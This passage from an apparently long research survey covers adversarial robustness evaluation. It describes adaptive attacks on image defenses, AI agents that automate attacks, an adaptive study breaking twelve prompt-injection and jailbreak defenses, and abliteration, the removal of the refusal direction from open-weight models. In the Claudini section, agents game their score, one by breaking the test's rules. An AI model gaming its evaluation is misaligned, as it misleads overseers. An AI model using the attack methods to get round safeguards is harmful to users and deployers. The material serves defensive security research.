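which is positive exactly when *t* has the highest score. In the example, the useless change leaves this value at −3 and the successful one raises it to 1. Once *t* was ahead, the attack raised its score further to avoid rejection. The team repeated this for every wrong label and kept the best result. With the threshold set so that the defense turned away 5% of harmless pictures, accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the detectors. More steps and more random starting points lowered accuracy by only about one further point, so the team believed that 37% was close to the true figure.

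An inconsistent loss can still work. One of the thirteen defenses took a majority vote among three networks, two of them with coarsely rounded weights. Tramèr's team attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, since an attacker only has to win two votes, but they tried it first because it was simple. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a bound of 0.031. The designers had reported 13.5% at a bound of 0.1, which allows changes more than three times as large.

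### k-Winners-Take-All

k-Winners-Take-All was designed to obscure gradients, whereas most of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 had done so as a side effect. In each layer, the method keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The version that Tramèr's team attacked kept one in ten. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, which makes the output jump. On CIFAR-10, against perturbations of up to 8/255, the designers reported 13.1% accuracy for a network using the method with ordinary training and 50.0% for one using it with adversarial training.

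Tramèr's team first questioned the choice of attacks. The designers had assumed that a gradient attack is always stronger than one that only queries the model. They had also treated adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy as the strongest black-box test. But such examples often fail to transfer, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if they start training from different random weights.

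The team then ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps, where the designers had used at most 40. The loss swung up and down without reliably improving, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. To see why, the researchers plotted the classifier's scores while changing a picture by up to 0.1% in a random direction. The plot looked like an irregular staircase, with nearly flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient gives only the slope of one stair, with no information about the jumps on either side.

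A staircase still has an overall slope. The team estimated this slope at every step of the final attack from 20,000 random changes to the picture, spread over a region about as wide as the allowed bound. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone keeps accuracy above 40% on a network of the same type, so k-Winners-Take-All had removed nearly all of its benefit, probably because the attack used in training was too weak, as with thermometer encoding.

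### An ensemble of networks that disagree

Another of the thirteen defenses used several networks trained together, with a term in the training loss that encouraged them to disagree about the wrong labels. It had no jumps, randomness or detector. Its designers hoped that a change that fooled one network would fail on the others. They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.01.

Nothing in this design should disturb a gradient, so Tramèr's team expected standard attacks to work if someone ran them properly. In the published results, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model at a bound of 0.02 (30.4% against 27.8%), which was unlikely for a method that had not trained on attacks. The designers had listed many attacks, but three of them were nearly identical and had run for only ten steps each. The team hypothesized that these three had stopped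 too early.

They started from the designers' own code and changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts at each picture | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining pictures | 0% |

The added attack works in the opposite direction from projected gradient descent. It starts from a heavily altered picture that the ensemble already gets wrong, then moves toward the original along the border between right and wrong answers. Running projected gradient descent for more than 250 steps had made no difference, so a designer who checked only whether more steps helped might have concluded that about 10% of the pictures were safe.

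### Combining attacks picture by picture

Suppose a classifier labels ten pictures correctly. Attack A fools it on pictures 1 to 6, and attack B fools it on pictures 5 to 10. Each attack alone reduces accuracy to 40%. But each picture is vulnerable to at least one of them, so accuracy against both together is 0%. A table that lists the attacks separately would show 40% twice and omit the combined result.

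An attacker with white-box access can run both attacks on each picture and keep whichever works. Let *c*(*a*, *x*) be 1 if the classifier is still right about picture *x* after attack *a*, and 0 if it is wrong. For *n* pictures, the combined figure can never be higher than the figure for the best single attack:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \min_{a} c(a,x) \;\le\; \min_{a} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} c(a,x)$$

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the combined figure. They found that the best single attack often comes close to it, but the combined figure makes it easier to compare defenses when one does better against some attacks and worse against others.

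Combining attackers also helps against language models. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, used three language models to attack AI agents over many rounds. Together, the three found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. They also had three times as many attempts, which may explain some of the gain.

### AutoAttack

Even designers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines sometimes overestimated their defenses. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to the tuning that good attacks required, and built AutoAttack, a test that requires no tuning. It runs four fixed attacks on every picture and counts the defense as having failed on that picture if any of them succeeds.

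Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust the step size automatically. They begin with large steps and check progress at preset points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best picture so far. A designer can no longer weaken the test by choosing a poor step size.

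These two attacks use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network's raw scores are very large, as happened with defensive distillation. For the other, Croce and Hein designed a loss that does not depend on the size of the scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z_i* is the raw score for label *i*, *y* is the correct label, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. If a defense multiplies all the scores by 100, the loss is −400/800, which is still −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong labels in turn.

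The third attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth makes random changes to the picture and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so masked gradients do not affect it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, mostly from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, by more than ten percentage points for 13. For the other model, its figure was within 0.03 points of the reported one, which the designers had obtained with an attack that needed far more computation. AutoAttack also gave lower figures than reported in all nine tests on defenses with random components.

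Any of the four attacks can fail badly on its own. On one model, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack but zero under the attack with the new loss. On another, whose designers had reported 58.6% accuracy under attack, the two strongest attacks left 33.61% and 31.19%. All four together left 29.35%, so the attacks had succeeded on partly different pictures.

AutoAttack soon became a standard test. By 2022, a public leaderboard called RobustBench covered more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard listed each model's AutoAttack result next to the lowest accuracy any attack had achieved, since the two could differ. In that paper, a program chose the combination of attacks, which Croce and Hein had picked by hand for AutoAttack.

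### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could be more than that, and wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They offered an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. They also noted that tools such as AutoAttack cannot be applied directly to many of the defenses they had studied, including detectors.

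Both teams tested four of the same defenses. On two of them, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while Tramèr's team broke the defense completely. For example, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a k-Winners-Take-All network only to 18.5%. But AutoAttack did better against an adversarially trained version of ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. It reduced accuracy to 26.3%, compared with 32% for the hand-built attack by Tramèr's team, though the two teams may have tested different versions.

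The informal theorem applies to a fixed attack, because a designer can build a defense that withstands it. It doesn't rule out a program that reads the code of a new defense and writes a new attack for it. No such program existed in 2020, but AI agents can now attempt this.

### AutoAdvExBench

Carlini and Tramèr, who co-wrote the 2020 study, later helped build a benchmark for such agents, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team started from more than 600,000 research papers and filtered them down to 211 diverse image defenses with public code. They got the code from only 46 papers to run, which gave them 51 defenses for the agents to attack. They added 24 from an online course, whose creators had rewritten published defenses to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible.

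For each defense, an agent receives the code, a working way to run the model, and 1,000 pictures, and may also see the paper. It must return altered versions of the pictures, keeping the changes within a standard limit. The attack succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The benchmark gives agents the same task that human attackers do for their own papers, and a program can check the result.

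General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so the researchers built an agent that worked in four stages: run the defended model, obtain a gradient, try a one-step attack, and extend it to many steps. With the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this agent broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke fewer exercises (54%) but more real defenses (21%), so success on exercises was a poor guide to success on research code.

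Many of the failures were ordinary programming problems. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defenses running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made the one-step attack work on 13, and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an obsolete version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. The agents also had trouble with the reasoning that an adaptive attack requires. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, they never found the correct fix.

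People had already published attacks that broke some of these defenses, so the models may have seen those attacks in training. The researchers doubted that this had helped much, because giving an agent the published attack did not significantly raise its success rate. They also warned that they had simplified some defenses or run them with poor settings, so breaking a defense on the benchmark does not refute the original paper's claim.

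Scores rose within months. The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defenses, while the best ensemble of agents broke 87% and 37%. These models are now well over a year old, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

### Claudini

In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues instead asked AI agents to improve the general algorithms that researchers use to attack language models with white-box access. These algorithms search for a short piece of text that, when added to the input, makes a model produce a chosen output. The main agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 published algorithms and their results. It wrote a new algorithm, tested it within a fixed computing budget, studied the score and tried again, about 100 times per run.

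Against an open-weight safety filter, the best resulting algorithm succeeded on 80% of test requests, compared with 48% for the best published one. The researchers also had agents develop algorithms for a meaningless task, forcing small models to output random text. They then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist such attacks. The agents' best algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best published algorithm succeeded in 82%, even after a conventional program had tuned its settings. The agents had never worked on that model or on prompt injection, so they had not simply fitted their algorithms to one target.

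Most of the agents' improvement came from combining parts of published algorithms and adjusting their settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search got stuck. The agents also depended on the human work they started from. When the researchers gave the Claude agent only one published algorithm and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection (lower is better). But an attacker may not need to invent much, since Tramèr's team also used known techniques to break thirteen defenses.

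Agents that optimize a score can also improve it without finding better attacks. One agent, running on GPT-5.5, found that it could start the search from the text it was supposed to force the model to output. Its algorithm had the lowest loss of all the agents' algorithms on new random targets, but it did worse at prompt injection than the tuned published algorithms. In another run, the Claude agent ran out of real improvements and began to break the rules of the test, for instance by using longer text than allowed. Its reported loss fell sharply, but the attacks did not work better on new targets.

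Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defense should at least survive a search of this kind. Such a search can expose an evaluation that relied on weak or badly tuned attacks, as the designers' evaluation of the ensemble did. But it has not yet replaced the work of deciding which loss to optimize. In *Claudini*, the researchers chose the loss and told the agents to lower it, whereas Tramèr's team often broke a defense by working out that its designers had been optimizing the wrong loss.

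## Why did twelve language-model defenses fail under stronger testing?

Most designers of language-model defenses did not use adaptive testing, in which attacks are fitted to the defense, although it had become normal for image classifiers. They used fixed lists of known jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran a published attack algorithm unchanged and with little compute. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) fitted attacks to twelve of these defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, whereas most of the designers had reported success rates near zero.

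Nasr and thirteen colleagues released the study in October 2025 and later published it at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich, Northeastern University and a few smaller organizations.

### The twelve defenses

Three of the defenses change only the text the model reads. Spotlighting adds markers to help the model distinguish the user's words from outside material. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model still follows it. RPO adds a passage tuned by an optimization program to prevent jailbreaks.

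Three others train the model on examples of attacks. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign do this for prompt injection, and circuit breakers do it for jailbreaks. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the study's main contributors, had helped design StruQ.

Four of the defenses are filters, separate models that screen what the main model reads or writes: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, look for prompt injections by running a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

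No single benchmark suited all twelve defenses, so the team mostly kept the tests that the designers had used. It tested the two jailbreak defenses on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and eight of the others on AgentDojo, which simulates an AI agent that can use tools such as email and a calendar. In AgentDojo, the agent works on a user's task, and some of the material it reads contains an injection. The team compared its own attacks with AgentDojo's fixed, hand-written attack on 80 test cases.

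### Four kinds of attacker

All four attackers worked in a loop. They proposed a text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result, and used the best attempts to produce the next ones.

The first attacker used gradients, as in projected gradient descent. This works less well on text than on pictures because an attacker can change a pixel by a fraction of a percent but has to replace a word with a different word, which may change the model's behavior unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues considered gradient attacks on text unreliable and used one only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. The AI agents in *Claudini* have since found better gradient-based algorithms.

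The second attacker used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. A language model without safety training wrote an attack, received the defended model's reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds in all. After many sessions, the team adjusted the attacking model's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely.

The third attacker was a search program that needed no access to the target's weights. It kept a pool of earlier attempts and used a language model to write new variants of them. A second language model rated every attempt from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would not have separated near misses from hopeless attempts. The program could make up to 800 attempts at each test case, but its results usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

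The fourth attacker was a group of more than 500 people who entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. They wrote prompt injections, watched the agent respond step by step, and revised them.

### The results

The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. Against StruQ, it made the model output a chosen phrase in every case tested. The search attacker raised the success rate against Spotlighting from as low as 1% to above 95%. Meta-SecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate, and the search attacker reached 96%.

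With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard. It succeeded against MELON 76% of the time, rising to 95% when the attacker knew how the defense worked. Data Sentinel did no better than no defense. The team checked the successful attacks by hand because automated judges can be fooled.

The results for Spotlighting depend heavily on the model that it protects:

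| Model | Added defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% |

The 1% figure comes from combining Spotlighting with Meta-SecAlign, which had already reduced the fixed attack's success to 5%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely affected even the fixed attack, and the search needed a median of 14 attempts to succeed with Spotlighting and 13 without it.

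GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant of these models, and Spotlighting did seem to help it. Nasr and colleagues believe that attacks with a larger budget would have high success rates against this model too, but they did not test this.

### Why fixed tests mislead

A defense may do well on a fixed test because its designers fitted it to the same kind of attack. The table shows that the extra training given to Meta-SecAlign 70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5% but the search's only from 100% to 96%. The search looked for attacks unlike those the model had learned to resist in training.

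Training against a weak attack had similarly undermined thermometer encoding. The three training defenses in the 2025 study used some optimized examples, but Nasr and colleagues still compare them to image defenses trained on weak or precomputed attacks.

A defense can also score well on a fixed test because the underlying model already resists the attack. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, so any defense added to that model would get a perfect score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Claude Haiku 4.5, against which the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defense.

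Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses with a much weaker adaptive attacker than the 2025 study had used. Their attacker did not know which defense it faced, learned only how often each injection succeeded, and had six rounds to improve its injections. On GPT-4o mini, it still raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%. A defense can therefore lose much of its apparent protection even when the attacker has no expertise or large budget.

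Some defenses fail even against attacks that aren't adapted to them. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that browse the web by looking at screenshots. Their adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Against one defense, SnapGuard, the success rate rose from 15.9% with a fixed attack to 80.6% with an adaptive one. But the fixed attack already succeeded at least 87% of the time against most of the other defenses, so adapting it could add little.

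They also trained one detector on the fixed attack pages. It then stopped every attack in that set, but it did so by treating most pop-ups as dangerous. For one type of agent, it also flagged 77% of harmless pop-ups.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared the search with the human competitors on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The fixed attack succeeded on none of them. The search succeeded on 69%, and at least one person succeeded on every scenario.

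This comparison favors the people, because many of them attempted each scenario independently while the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search was thus about as good as a strong individual, but the people as a group found attacks that it missed.

Most individual attempts failed, but participants still found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. Between 0.4% and 43.7% of submissions against Spotlighting worked, depending on the model. The competition used only one combination of user task and attacker's goal for each defense, so these rates may not hold for other tasks.

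### What the success rates leave out

The twelve success rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the team used different benchmarks and attackers for different defenses and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. The attacks also differ in severity, since making a model produce a set phrase is less serious than making an agent send private files to a stranger.

The attackers had large computing budgets because the study was meant to test whether each defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take. A defense that adds a day of work may still deter someone with little skill or patience. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters are easy to install and can block unsophisticated attacks, and recommend them as one limited layer of protection.

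Even limited protection can make an agent much less useful. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no defense, but only 39% with PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters. Making the filter less sensitive might reduce this loss, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep its modest robustness.

### Restricting what an agent may do

All twelve defenses depend on a model to recognize or resist an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, to show why this is risky. Prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred. Some designers therefore assume that some attacks will succeed, and use ordinary software to limit the consequences.

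The simplest case is keeping a secret out of a model's answers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense setups with an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The one that held used application code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easy to write when the programmer can specify exactly what to look for.

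Agents need a more complex design, because harmful and harmless actions often use the same tools. The best-known is CaMeL, which divides the work between two language models, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out every step. The second reads the outside material and extracts what the program needs, such as an email address, but it cannot change the steps. An injection in an email may therefore corrupt the address, but it cannot add a step that deletes files.

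A corrupted address is dangerous too, so CaMeL also tracks data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before the agent uses a tool, the system can check these labels against a policy, which might, for example, forbid sending a private document to an address that came from a stranger's email.

This protection limits what the agent can do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the first model cannot plan a task if the untrusted material specifies the steps. One example is a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Ma and colleagues found that such requests were also the easiest to attack. On an undefended GPT-4o mini agent, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more specific kinds of request.

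Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where the plan did not depend on outside material. Five of the researchers had also helped design CaMeL, so tests by others are especially useful.

### Independent tests of these designs

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and may update them as the agent works. Progent reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack aimed at the rule-writing model did no better, with a success rate of 2.6%.

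The test was small, with eight user tasks in each of three simulated settings, and the attack may have been weak. In one setting, no attack worked even without a defense. The agent ran on a model with only 7 billion weights, and the researchers tried just one adaptive template. They suspect that the template's disguise also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, is building security tools on the same approach.

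Ma and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their adaptive attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defense and 7.7% with Progent. They found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defenses overall, but it also reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL likewise had the lowest attack success rate on newly generated cases, at 2.5% and 5% on two models. Under attack, those models completed 25% and 32.5% of their tasks with CaMeL, compared with 35% and 70% without it.

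These tests mostly planted instructions. An attacker can instead plant false information and let the agent continue with its task. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) made false data appear to come from a trusted source. An undefended agent running on GPT-5.2 followed planted instructions only 0.2% of the time, but the false data misled it 49.1% of the time. Progent reduced this to 22.2%, and CaMeL with its usual policies reduced it to 23.1%. The researchers traced CaMeL's failures to a bug that dropped the labels from some values, and reported it to CaMeL's designers.

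CaMeL's strict mode, which tracks data more thoroughly, stopped all 108 of these attacks. But the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defense. CaMeL's designers had reported a much smaller drop in their own tests, from 84% to 77%.

Restricting an agent's tool calls helps little when the harmful action looks like the one the user wanted. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that settles a dispute over a damaged item. According to the store's records, the authorized refund is $899.99, but the buyer's evidence lists $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so a rule that permits refunds will not catch the wrong amount. Across 90 cases of this general kind, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defense and 15.4% with a defense that restricted tool calls.

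The choice of test can even reverse how defenses rank. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Neither adaptation measurably reduced the success of fixed attacks, while the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign reduced it by 55% and the larger version by 74%. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their results apply only to these adaptations. They also did not use an adaptive attacker, and the 2025 search had defeated the same larger version of Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time.

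## What does removing the refusal direction show about safety training?

Most of the attacks on chatbots and agents described so far changed the text a model read, but an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model can change the model itself. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one small edit stops many chat models from refusing harmful requests and barely affects their other abilities. People often take this result as evidence that safety training is shallow, meaning that it teaches a model when to decline but leaves its knowledge and skills in place.

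### Finding and removing the direction

For each piece of text, a language model keeps a list of thousands of activations. Each of the model's layers reads this list and adds its results to it. We can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just after the instruction ended, when the model was about to answer. They averaged the activations for each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, and dividing it by its length gives a unit direction:

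$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (4, 5) on harmful instructions and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8).

Directional ablation subtracts from every activation *x* its component along this direction:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

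If the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along it. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) leaves (1.44, −1.08). The new activation has no component along the refusal direction, since 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0, and everything at right angles to that direction stays the same. In a real model, this removes one dimension out of thousands.

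The researchers computed a candidate direction for each layer and several text positions. They chose the one that best disabled refusal on a separate set of instructions without much changing the model's behavior on harmless instructions, then removed it at every layer. An attacker can get exactly the same effect permanently by editing the weights so that no layer writes along that direction. This takes no further training or examples of harmful answers, and it cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights. The edit is now called abliteration, and many people share edited models online.

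### What happened to the models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of harm, including fraud, malware and disinformation. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. After ablation, refusals fell sharply, from 95% to 1% for Llama 3 8B.

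The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as apologies. This method can miss evasive or useless answers, so they also had a safety classifier judge each answer. It rated 97% of Llama 3 8B's answers safe before ablation and 15% afterwards, so some answers were harmless even though the model had not refused. One edited model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a mixture of household ingredients, and the classifier judged the answer safe.

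On a second test set, the result depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The edit succeeded 22.6% of the time on Llama 2 7B with its default system prompt and 79.9% of the time without it. An attacker who has the weights can leave the system prompt out.

Removing the refusal direction changed general ability little. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on grade-school mathematics. Qwen 7B had the largest drop, losing 6.3 points in mathematics. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

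In the reverse test, Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to the activations while the models read 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

### What "necessary and sufficient" means

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal because the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests without it, and sufficient because adding it makes them refuse requests they would otherwise answer. Refusal could still depend on other things as well.

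The experiment also doesn't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it the refusal direction because of its effect, and acknowledge that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

The effect depends on which direction is removed. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) applied the attack to a model with 320 billion weights and found that removing a random direction at right angles to the refusal direction left refusal unchanged. At this scale, the model still refused some categories of request even after the refusal direction itself was removed.

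### The argument that safety training is shallow

Models answer dangerous questions as soon as the refusal direction is deleted, without any new training data. Deleting one direction could not restore knowledge that safety training had removed, so the knowledge must have been there all along. Researchers have since used the same operation to recover knowledge from models that had supposedly unlearned it.

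Safety training seems to connect an existing direction to the act of refusing, rather than create the direction. Arditi and colleagues compared four chat models with their base models, which had only learned to predict text and did not refuse. In the base models, harmful instructions but not harmless ones already produced activations that pointed strongly along the corresponding chat model's refusal direction.

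Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found a similar gap between knowledge and refusal without removing the refusal direction. They asked models benchmark questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, both as multiple choice and in open form, without the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B refused many of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice versions. Its multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions it usually refused in open form as on those it never refused. On the questions it usually refused, its activations were about three times as closely aligned with the refusal direction in the open version as in the multiple-choice version. The evidence from a second model, Qwen3 8B, was much weaker. Picking one of four options also takes less knowledge than writing a usable answer.

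Ablation gives an attacker access to what the model can already do, which may not be much. *Ablating Safety* (2026) treats a drop in refusals as evidence only that the surface behavior has gone, and requires better scores on the task itself before calling a model more useful to an attacker. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites a test in which removing a direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but raised a score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

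The attack requires the weights, so it does not work on a model that users can reach only through a company's servers. But jailbreaks that use only text may act on the same direction. Arditi and colleagues studied only one string of text, which disabled refusal in the small model Qwen 1.8B, and found that it strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while random text of the same length did not. They caution that their main finding may not hold for larger, proprietary or future models. That finding covers the safety training that five model families received by 2024, and does not prove that all safety training must be shallow.

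### One direction or many?

Subtracting one average from another always gives a single direction, so the method could not have found a second one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions with gradient descent instead. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests but left its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. On average, removing the resulting directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than removing the difference between averages did, so part of that loss came from a crude estimate of the direction.

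Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for regions of refusal directions, called cones. A cone contains every direction made by adding positive amounts of a few basis directions. In two dimensions, the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in small models.

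Two directions at right angles may still not be independent, because later layers mix them. Removing one often weakened the other in later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that did not affect each other this way. They found several that each disabled refusal more often than a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the original refusal direction. They take this as evidence of several separate mechanisms. However, they trained all the directions toward the same target answers, produced using the original refusal direction, and acknowledge that the shared target may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

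*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the direction differently, into harmfulness and refusal. At the last word of an instruction, a model's activations mainly reflect whether the instruction is harmful. A few positions later, at the end of the full input, they mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. When a model accepts a harmful instruction, its activations resemble those for other harmful instructions at the first position and those for accepted instructions at the second.

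To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues followed harmless instructions with a question about whether the instructions could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The second result is ambiguous because "No" can also be a refusal, so the refusal direction might have produced it whether or not the model internally represented the instruction as harmful. When a reader raised a related point in the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers replied that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by directly eliciting words of refusal.

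The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals supports the argument that safety training is shallow. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left a strong harmfulness signal, and training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found the same separation across languages. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of translated harmful requests in the languages with the most training data, and over 70% in those with much less. In many of these failures, a simple classifier could still identify the request as harmful from the model's activations.

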